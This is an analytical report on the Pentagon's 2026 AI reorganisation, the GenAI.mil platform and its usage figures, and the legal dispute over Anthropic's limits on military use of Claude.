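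Hegseth did give the office a new way to challenge refusals to share data. From January 2026, any part of the department that denied it data had seven days to justify the decision to Michael, who could overrule the denial or take it to Feinberg. Under Hicks, the officer could go straight to the deputy secretary, but there was no deadline for justifying a denial. The new procedure may work better while Michael is determined to get the data. If a later under secretary is less interested, the office will have trouble taking its case further.

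### The January 2026 memos

Hegseth issued three memos dated 9 January 2026 and gave a speech about them three days later at SpaceX's site in Texas, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). "Department of War" is a secondary name that President Trump gave the Department of Defense in September 2025. One memo split Advana into three parts, another reorganised the Pentagon's innovation bodies, and the third set out the AI strategy.

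In the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), Hegseth complained of "a tangle of overlapping organizations and confused authority". He grouped six of them under Michael:

- the CDAO, which was to supply AI and data infrastructure to the others;
- the Defense Innovation Unit;
- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new military technology;
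- the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons;
- the Test Resource Management Center;
- the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies that the military depends on.

Hegseth also abolished three committees that had overseen innovation and replaced them with one, which Michael chairs. He told Michael to review all six bodies every year to ensure each "earns its place".

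Michael defended the arrangement before a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026. In his *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), he blamed the old structure for duplicated effort and for technology that never reached the troops. He told the subcommittee's chairman, without giving an example, that he and the heads of the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit could now make sure they were not paying for the same thing two or three times.

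Shanahan liked the reasoning but expected friction. He asked whether a company with a good idea should now approach Michael, his committee, one of the six organizations or all of them. Mike Groen, his successor at the JAIC, agreed and said he looked forward to the Pentagon writing code instead of drawing organization charts.

In his speech, Hegseth named Cameron Stanley as chief digital and AI officer. Stanley followed Palmieri, Matty and Mapes, and was the fourth person to run the office since Plumb left a year earlier. He had led Project Maven in 2021 and 2022, served as chief data officer to the under secretary for intelligence until 2024, and then worked for Amazon Web Services, according to CDAO's *Leadership*.

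The office's internal structure also changed. A February 2025 chart showed deputies for policy, acquisition and "scaled capabilities", meaning its large platforms and analytics (CDAO, 2025). By September 2026 the office still had a deputy for policy, but also one each for warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise" (office work), the three areas of the new AI strategy. The warfighting and intelligence deputies, Davey Gibian and Rob Malpass, had both previously worked for Palantir.

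Rebuilding the staff was harder. Michael said in December 2025 that people with advanced AI skills could earn far more in private industry. In June 2026 the Pentagon was recruiting a "War Force" of young technologists for two-year terms (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). In November an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts in the office were unfilled.

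### The AI strategy and its seven projects

In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) assigned the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects". Several involve AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps for a user.

| Project | What it should produce |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons, from contests that pair elite units with technology companies |
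| Agent Network | AI agents that help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulations that keep US forces ahead of opponents who also use AI |
| Open Arsenal | New military capabilities within hours, not years, of receiving technical intelligence |
| Project Grant | A way to deter enemies through "dynamic pressure" instead of fixed deployments |
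| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all three million staff, at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | A standard method for building and deploying agents for office work |

Each project was to have a single leader and a sponsoring organization. Hegseth wanted the first demonstration by actual users within six months, by 9 July 2026. He told every service, combatant command and defense agency to choose at least three projects of its own to follow these seven, and told the CDAO to rank them all by speed and impact. The office also had to get the newest commercial models to the military within 30 days of their public release. Contracts for AI services would have to permit "any lawful use".

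Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean that a system pursues the goals its makers intended.

Hegseth ordered Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which he called a "SWAT team" in his speech. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the team could waive any requirement not set by law and take other problems to the deputy secretary. This gave the board a power that the Defense Digital Service's directors had used without authority. Hegseth listed testing among the barriers, along with contracting and slow security approvals, so the board could also waive checks meant to find faults before troops use a system.

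Stanley had 30 days to decide how to measure the speed of each project, and then had to report the results to Feinberg and Michael every month. Hegseth also asked for measures of how much people used each system and how it affected their missions, and said that future funding would depend mainly on these usage and mission measures. The monthly reports would be the best test of whether the new structure works, but Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to Congress contains none of the speed figures, so outsiders have to rely on announcements and testimony.

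### Did the office deliver faster?

Mapes said in May 2026 that the move had made AI "more prominent" and "freed us up to move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The one practical reason he gave was that the office no longer had to maintain its own business staff and could concentrate on delivering tools. That is plausible, but he did not compare any project's speed before and after the move.

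In his written statement of 14 May, Stanley said the office had cut the time it took to award other transaction agreements "from years to as little as 45 days" since July 2025. He told the subcommittee that day that the figure was six days, according to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. Both figures describe the fastest case, whereas the office's Tradewinds marketplace was already reporting an average of 51 days to reach a contract by September 2024. The contracts may not be comparable, but the office was able to buy quickly before it moved.

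Stanley's most dramatic evidence was from the war with Iran, in which he said the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. Both platforms are older than the new structure, and Stanley credited years of work that began with Project Maven in 2017. The seven projects are a better test of the new structure, though their starting dates are unclear. Stanley told Congress in May that the office had launched all seven, but MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon announced the launch of one of them, Agent Network, on 25 June.

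GenAI.mil is the best evidence for Mapes's claim. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025, about four months after the office moved, and Michael said 1.4 million people had used it by May. But it opened a month before Hegseth made it a pace-setting project, so the strategy cannot explain the quick start. In May the department was still preparing to bring AI models to its classified networks.

Swarm Forge also appears to have moved quickly for a military project. According to CDAO's *Organization*, the office and US Special Operations Command took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. But the office's summary omits the number of drones and how well they worked, and in May Stanley still described the swarms as under test.

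Agent Network was at an earlier stage. Officials said in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but that commanders would still make every decision about targets. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. The CDAO planned to produce a framework first and the initial targeting agents "within the first year". The work was therefore only beginning when the program was announced in June, and the first agents may not arrive until 2027.

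Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) also reported doubts that the agents would be reliable. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, had argued in July 2025 that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each piece of text it produces, and that it will make up an answer if a task needs more. This is a real limit on a single short answer, but an agent can work through many steps and pass calculations to ordinary software. A defense intelligence official had a more practical concern. Many Pentagon offices were starting to use agents, and the official thought it would be nearly impossible to govern them all.

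Less is publicly known about the other four projects. Stanley described Ender's Foundry as a simulation environment that DARPA was helping to build with data from live exercises, but he did not say whether anyone was using it. According to CDAO, a Navy hackathon in San Diego from 16 to 19 June was meant to support projects including Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents. The organizers promised that the event would produce working software, but it is unconfirmed whether either project met the July deadline for a demonstration.

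Project Grant remains the hardest to judge because neither Stanley nor Hegseth said what the finished product would be. Stanley said that Indo-Pacific Command was helping to lead the project and that it would break down barriers between military and intelligence data.

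## How does GenAI.mil work, and how much is it used?

Of the seven pace-setting projects, GenAI.mil is the one most Pentagon staff have seen. The site runs on the department's unclassified network, and users need a common access card, the department's standard identity card (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). About three million service members, civilians and contractors are eligible.

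### What users can do on the site

A green banner at the top of the page reminds users that they may enter controlled unclassified information but nothing classified. The Pentagon also prohibited uploads of personal data, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025). That rule is hard to reconcile with some of the first uses that staff described, such as drafting awards packages and performance reviews, which are about named people.

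Users can choose among products from three companies. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists the main features of Google's product, and Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes the two newer ones.

| Product | Supplier | Available since | Main features besides chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | Google | 9 December 2025 | File uploads, web sources, long research reports, saved conversations, an agent builder |
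| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | 31 August 2026 | File uploads, projects, and "custom GPTs", which users set up for a particular task |
| Grok for Government | Starshield AI | 31 August 2026 | A choice of faster or more thorough reasoning, workspaces, and "playbooks" that staff can reuse |

A defense official who spoke to Nextgov liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The Pentagon lets users choose which model to use.

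### A task from start to finish

An infantry corporal, one of the first users DefenseScoop interviewed, had used the site to help write standard operating procedures, which are a unit's fixed instructions for routine jobs. Suppose he now needs a procedure for running a rifle range. He logs in with his card, opens Gemini and follows the same method as before. He drafts an outline, lists the content he wants and tells the model exactly what the document should achieve.

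He can also upload the unit's old procedure and the local range rules. The software searches those files for passages relevant to his request and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then use the rules as well as its training, so its answer is less likely to include a made-up rule.

Gemini can also use material from the web. At the launch, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) said that checking against Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented answers. But a defense official told DefenseScoop that Gemini seemed to draw on a stored copy of web pages unless the user turned the setting off, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy". Both claims could be partly right, because a web page may stop the model from inventing a safety distance but still supply one that is out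 of date or belongs to another service. The corporal would do better with the web source off for this task, though the official doubted that an average user would know to look for the setting.

When the draft comes back, he has to check each distance, signal and duty against the rifle range's rules before showing it to his superiors. The real corporal said the model had covered points he had not thought of, but warned that it made mistakes and that users had to proofread and check everything. The site gives the same reminder.

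If the corporal's company writes many such procedures, he can build an agent to help. Google announced a tool for this, Agent Designer, in March 2026. It requires little or no programming, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The corporal would give the agent standing instructions and reference files, and the next soldier would only have to enter the details of the new job.

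### Where the prompts and files go

The corporal's prompt goes to a model in a part of Google's cloud that the Pentagon has authorized for its data, not to the public version of Gemini. Many suppliers build a physically separate cloud for government customers, but Google runs government work on the same infrastructure as its commercial business and uses software to keep the two apart, according to AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored. Jonathan Hudgins, a manager at Google's public sector business and an Air Force reserve officer, said this shared setup was why Gemini 3.5 Flash reached GenAI.mil on the day of its public release.

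OpenAI runs ChatGPT Mil in authorized government cloud infrastructure. OpenAI said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the data would stay in the government environment and that it would not use them to train its public or commercial models. This answered one of the questions staff had raised about the site in December 2025, though only for OpenAI's product. Staff had also wanted to know who could see their prompts. That is unconfirmed, as is how long the department and its suppliers keep them.

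### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

The military had its own chatbots before GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed NIPRGPT, and staff elsewhere used CamoGPT and AskSage. The services had different rules for these tools, and disputes over data and purchasing slowed them down. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. How much of this money has gone to GenAI.mil is unconfirmed.

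The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, the successor to Task Force Lima, led the work on GenAI.mil under Research and Engineering. The site launched 54 days after the order, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. On 9 December 2025, a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers. A senior Army official said people in his office wondered whether someone had hacked them. In a memo the same day, Hegseth confirmed the site was real and told staff to work it into their daily routines "immediately", as Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*.

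By early February 2026 every service in the department had adopted GenAI.mil as its main generative AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026). The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was instead developing a tool called Ask Hamilton. The Navy made GenAI.mil mandatory. The Air Force began to retire NIPRGPT, while the Army let its staff keep some of their older models.

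One defense official told DefenseScoop in December that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than the older NIPRGPT. The older systems let a unit assemble its own collection of trusted documents for the model to search. But a senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the department had given its staff, if not the best.

On 26 June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil. Stanley said the move would put the tool on a platform open to all staff (CDAO, 2026). Three days earlier, the office had announced that users would be able to search the policies on GenAI.mil from 26 June. On that day it offered only a test version and promised the full one later in the summer, but still closed the old application (CDAO, 2026).

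ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on 31 August. Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon had also promised at the launch, did not join because Anthropic and the department could not agree on limits to its use. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Having three suppliers helps because staff can quickly switch chatbots. It helps less with agents, because a unit that has built dozens of them with Google's tool may have to rebuild them for ChatGPT.

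### Why ChatGPT took until August

The Pentagon announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February 2026, but staff waited almost seven months for it. According to Nextgov, developers began building a version that could handle controlled unclassified information only that month, and it had to be separate from the commercial product.

A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". The department has to find enough computing power, keep track of users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, builds the environment. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

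In June an OpenAI official still expected to deliver in "early July". Nobody has said publicly which step caused the further delay of almost two months. OpenAI compares poorly with Google partly because Google already had an authorized environment when it added Gemini 3.5 Flash, whereas OpenAI was bringing a whole new product to the site. The delay still shows how much work is needed to meet Hegseth's order that the newest models reach the military within 30 days of public release. OpenAI's next model will be a fairer test, because the environment now exists.

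### Classified networks

GenAI.mil began as an unclassified site, and the Pentagon wants to extend it to classified work. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying on 30 June 2026 that the office was "looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels". The same article reports that the site already offered products from OpenAI, Google and other companies at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified work. That conflicts with Stanley's remark and with the launch of ChatGPT on the site two months later as a tool for unclassified work.

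The article may have confused GenAI.mil with the department's wider effort to put commercial AI on classified networks. The Special Operations Association of America noted in *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* that the Pentagon had cited GenAI.mil's user numbers when it announced progress on classified AI that spring. It is unconfirmed whether GenAI.mil itself has since reached a classified network.

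Computing power is one obstacle. Michael said in June that secret and top secret work needed a special cloud with no connection to other systems, so the department could not simply rent commercial capacity. The Pentagon requested nearly $30 billion for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The money would serve many systems besides GenAI.mil.

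### How many people use it?

All the figures for GenAI.mil's use come from the Pentagon, and officials and reporters have mixed up daily, weekly and cumulative counts.

| Date | Figure | Source | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Michael | Users of any AI tool at work, before the site took off |
| Early February 2026 | 1.1 million | Pentagon official | Everyone who had used the site so far |
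| 23 April | 1.2 million | Jacob Glassman, a Research and Engineering official | Everyone who had used the site so far |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | Michael | Everyone so far, though he said "every day" |
| 26 June | More than 1.6 million | CDAO | Everyone who had used the site so far |
| 30 June | Almost 1.7 million | Stanley | Everyone who had used the site so far |
| Late September | More than 2 million | Stanley | Users in one week |

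The figure of 80,000 is not a reliable starting point for measuring GenAI.mil's growth, because it seems to refer to users of earlier tools. Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that there had been 80,000 "AI users" in December, when staff did not know where to find AI tools or what the rules were. He then described launching Gemini to solve that problem. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, treated the number as GenAI.mil's own at its launch, and so presented a comparison between old and new tools as the site's growth rate.

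The June figure has caused more confusion. Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", and Constantin reported this as 1.5 million daily users. That is very unlikely to be right, because two weeks later the CDAO put the number of people who had ever used the site at just over 1.6 million. More than nine in ten of them would have had to use it every day.

The number of prompts also suggests that GenAI.mil did not have 1.5 million daily users. In June, Hegseth cited 1.3 million users and more than 77 million prompts, AFCEA reported. That is about 59 prompts per user in six months, or roughly two a week. If 1.5 million people had each entered just one prompt a day, they would have reached 77 million in under eight weeks. Some people may have used other AI systems every day, but that would not make them daily users of GenAI.mil.

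Stanley's end-of-June figure of almost 1.7 million users, which Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, fits the cumulative series. CNAS called the same 1.7 million people "active users" and said they made up more than 42 percent of the defense population, which implies a population of about four million. The share would be 57 percent with the Pentagon's usual population figure of three million, or 49 percent with the 3.5 million that Michael used in June.

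The September figure is the most informative because it covers a fixed period. More than two million people used the site in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That would be about two-thirds of those eligible. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok three weeks earlier may have raised the number, and some visitors may only have been curious. It is unconfirmed whether the count includes people who opened the site without entering a prompt, or counts people twice if they tried two models.

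In the same week, the Pentagon said that about half a million people were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That is about one in six of those eligible. The department's definition of the term is unconfirmed, but the figure may be a better guide to how many people rely on the site for their work.

The totals also partly reflect orders from leadership. Hegseth told everyone to log in, and Glassman said that staff were "pressurized" to use the site and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Glassman was not very concerned about reaching every employee, since many, such as mechanics, do not spend the day at a computer. He was more interested in the efficiencies.

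The figures for agents are even less certain. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. The CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in June, and a week later Stanley said "more than 100,000". CDO Magazine reported 870,000 sessions with agents by May. If there were 100,000 agents then, the average was fewer than nine sessions per agent. A few may have been very popular, while their makers tried many of the others only once or twice.

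### Does it save time?

In May 2026, the CDAO announced a GenAI.mil Task Force that would place technical experts inside operational units to build AI into their work, according to *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026). Army Captain Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh lead the task force.

The task force's first known work with Army units was at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, where its members joined the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps and set up agents. Collins reported that Research and Engineering said in a LinkedIn post that this had cut workflows "from days to minutes". It is unconfirmed which workflows these were, how many the team timed and whether the new time includes checking the results. The task force also came first among 57 teams at a military software contest, according to Hetrick, which suggests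 technical skill but is little evidence that the units at Fort Bragg now work faster.

Other claims about time savings have the same weakness. In its June announcements about GAMECHANGER, the CDAO said that GenAI.mil was cutting many tasks "from months to days", but gave no example. Hudgins said that administrative work takes two or three hours of an officer's day and that generative AI was "chipping away" at it, but he did not say how much of that time the site saves. He knows the work from his own service, but he also works for the company that sells Gemini.

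The most specific figure predates GenAI.mil and concerns a different tool. In *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, the U.S. Army said the tool had helped it update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week and had saved 50,000 hours. That is ten minutes saved per description, which is plausible for a short, repetitive text. But the figure is the Army's own estimate, and according to the announcement's full title, the AI tool wrote the article.

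Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, comparing the problem to measuring how much time people had saved by moving from typewriters to Microsoft Word. Although it is hard to quantify every benefit of a general tool, a unit could test a single task by timing two groups of staff, one with the site and one without. Someone who did not know which group had used the site could then grade the results. The department already had a reason to collect such evidence, because Hegseth's AI strategy had asked for measures of how each system affected its users' missions. The Navy has started an "AI Efficiency Challenge" with a four-step method for documenting gains, but its results are unconfirmed.

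*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, an Army War College publication, draws a lesson from early tanks and aircraft. Armies that believed the first claims about those weapons were likely to go wrong unless they also studied the support and new fighting methods the weapons required. So far, the Pentagon has mostly offered early claims about GenAI.mil, with less on the support and methods it requires.

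### Reports to Congress

Officials' favorite example of time saved is the drafting of reports that Congress requires. The Pentagon submitted about 1,400 of these in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Michael said in June that a person could load all the relevant papers into GenAI.mil and have a draft in five hours, instead of the 200 hours of staff time it would otherwise take. He was describing what a typical user might say, and he did not name a report or say that anyone had timed the work.

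Glassman's example was a real report, which he did not identify. The team responsible for it had lost people, and he told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Hale attributed this story to Michael, so a reader could easily mistake this one anecdote for two.

Generative AI suits this work in some ways, because many of the reports repeat the previous year's structure and staff can check the draft against the source documents. But Congress uses the reports to oversee the department, and a model can produce false figures that read as plausibly as true ones. Glassman's team used AI because it was short of people, which would also leave fewer people to catch errors. The only judgment of the report's quality came from the team that wrote it, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone told Congress how the team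 had produced it.

### Errors and security warnings

The first users reported mixed results. A reservist who asked Gemini for 60-day training plans told DefenseScoop that the plans were fine but lacked the military's own terms and contained some "AI slop", meaning generic filler. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the site until someone told him which tasks it was for. DefenseScoop interviewed a small group, most of them anonymously, little more than a week after the launch, so their views don't show how the site performs now. The rate of serious errors in its answers is unconfirmed.

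Several of them told DefenseScoop that they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide, although the Pentagon had promised free sessions from the first day and Lopez had given the address of an online course. Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for training by June and that there was a waiting list. That was about 3 percent of the users he claimed, although others may have learned from material online.

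Security experts worry most about what users type into GenAI.mil. Tyler Saltsman, a former Army officer, told DefenseScoop that users tend to paste in too much, including planning details, internal e-mails and tactics, in the hope of a better answer. Saltsman's company, EdgeRunner AI, sells AI systems to the military, so he stands to gain from doubts about a rival product, but several service members raised the same concern. Authorization at IL5 protects the data from outsiders but does not stop a user from entering something classified by mistake, or from assembling harmless facts into a sensitive whole, a danger that Task Force Lima had wanted researchers to study.

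Other experts warned that an adversary could "poison" a model by planting false or harmful material in its training data, DefenseScoop reported in February. None of them described an actual leak or attack on GenAI.mil. After the site expanded in August, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026), an opinion piece prompted by the expansion, argued that reliance on corporate AI was eroding discipline in the military.

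Michael acknowledged "risk in everything" but said that GenAI.mil had guardrails and clear written policies. He compared it to a web browser, which staff can also misuse and the department also governs with rules. The comparison works for forbidden searches but less well for other uses, because GenAI.mil also takes in whole documents and writes text that staff then sign.

He also said he was talking about the average employee, not the troops in Central Command. In August, Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI said ChatGPT was poorly suited to combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. The line between office work and operations is less clear in practice. OpenAI suggested that Northern Command could use ChatGPT Mil to plan and allocate resources, and the task force had already put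 agents into an airborne division's working routines.

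## Why was Claude kept off GenAI.mil, and who decides how models may be used?

The Pentagon kept Anthropic's AI model, Claude, off GenAI.mil because the company would not let the military use it for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then also began removing Claude from its classified networks, and two federal courts have reached different conclusions about whether the Pentagon acted legally.

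### The agreements of 2025

DefenseScoop reported that the CDAO first signed an agreement with OpenAI, then added Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July 2025. Each agreement allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much. The CDAO's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) gives the purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows" for many kinds of military work.

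The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that were released after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that ranged from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and the threats it faced. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest.

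Most of what the four companies agreed in 2025 about limits on use is unconfirmed. The best evidence concerns Anthropic and comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, largely through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

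Those two bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms. The Pentagon also did not treat the bans as a danger at the time. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support Top Secret projects.

### How the talks broke down

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael from December until early March.

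On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general rule when he ordered officials, in his AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". An exception for Anthropic would then have gone against the secretary's policy.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

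Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate the company. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

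Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. On 4 March Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic control, because the armed forces answer to an elected president and to laws that Congress passes, and Amodei isn't accountable to voters or Congress. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepted in a statement that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but said it could not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

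Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for a company's permission. Amodei responded that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage terms.

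But the value of a promise to stay within the law depends on what the law says and who interprets it. The government's lawyers usually make the first judgment, and outsiders may never learn of it if the work is classified. The Pentagon can also change its policy on autonomous weapons without Congress. The democratic argument also does not show why the Pentagon needed to do more than buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

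Anthropic made a different argument for each ban. On autonomous warfare, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. In an e-mail of 15 January, Amodei said the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the military's expertise. That is a reasonable claim for a manufacturer to make about its product, and Lin accepted as undisputed that such models can produce skewed or mistaken judgments.

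Anthropic's complaint about surveillance law was that AI, in Amodei's words, "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that lawmakers had not anticipated. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about people's travel, purchases and contacts. Human analysts could never read them all, but a model might combine them into a profile of each person. Every step could be legal even though Congress never considered the result.

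The reliability argument does not settle who would decide when Claude was reliable enough. Anthropic is not the only party with evidence, because the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. The surveillance argument is a strong reason for Congress to act but a weaker reason to rely on a supplier. Anthropic's terms covered only Claude, so they could not protect anyone from surveillance with another company's model, and Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was following them. The terms would also have needed precise definitions of "mass" surveillance and "autonomous" warfare, and the wording of the last drafts is unconfirmed.

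### The designation and the two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two laws, so there are two court cases. The first law, passed in 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the designation under the first law before Lin in California and the designation under the second in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

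The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that the company's terms amounted to an "operational veto". He also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. The last complaint concerned a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

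Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it in alarm. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the 2010 law.

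The evidence she cited is detailed and mostly comes from the government's own records and statements:

- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government stopped relying on the fear of a remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.
- The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect.
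- Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.
- The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The one it used came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract.
- Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and his letters did not discuss any.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under those restrictions for two years, and Hegseth and Trump had linked their announcements to the company's "arrogance" and politics. The government did not defend the ban on commercial activity and conceded that the ban had no basis in statute. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some of its claims against agencies that had taken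 no relevant action or only interim steps. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

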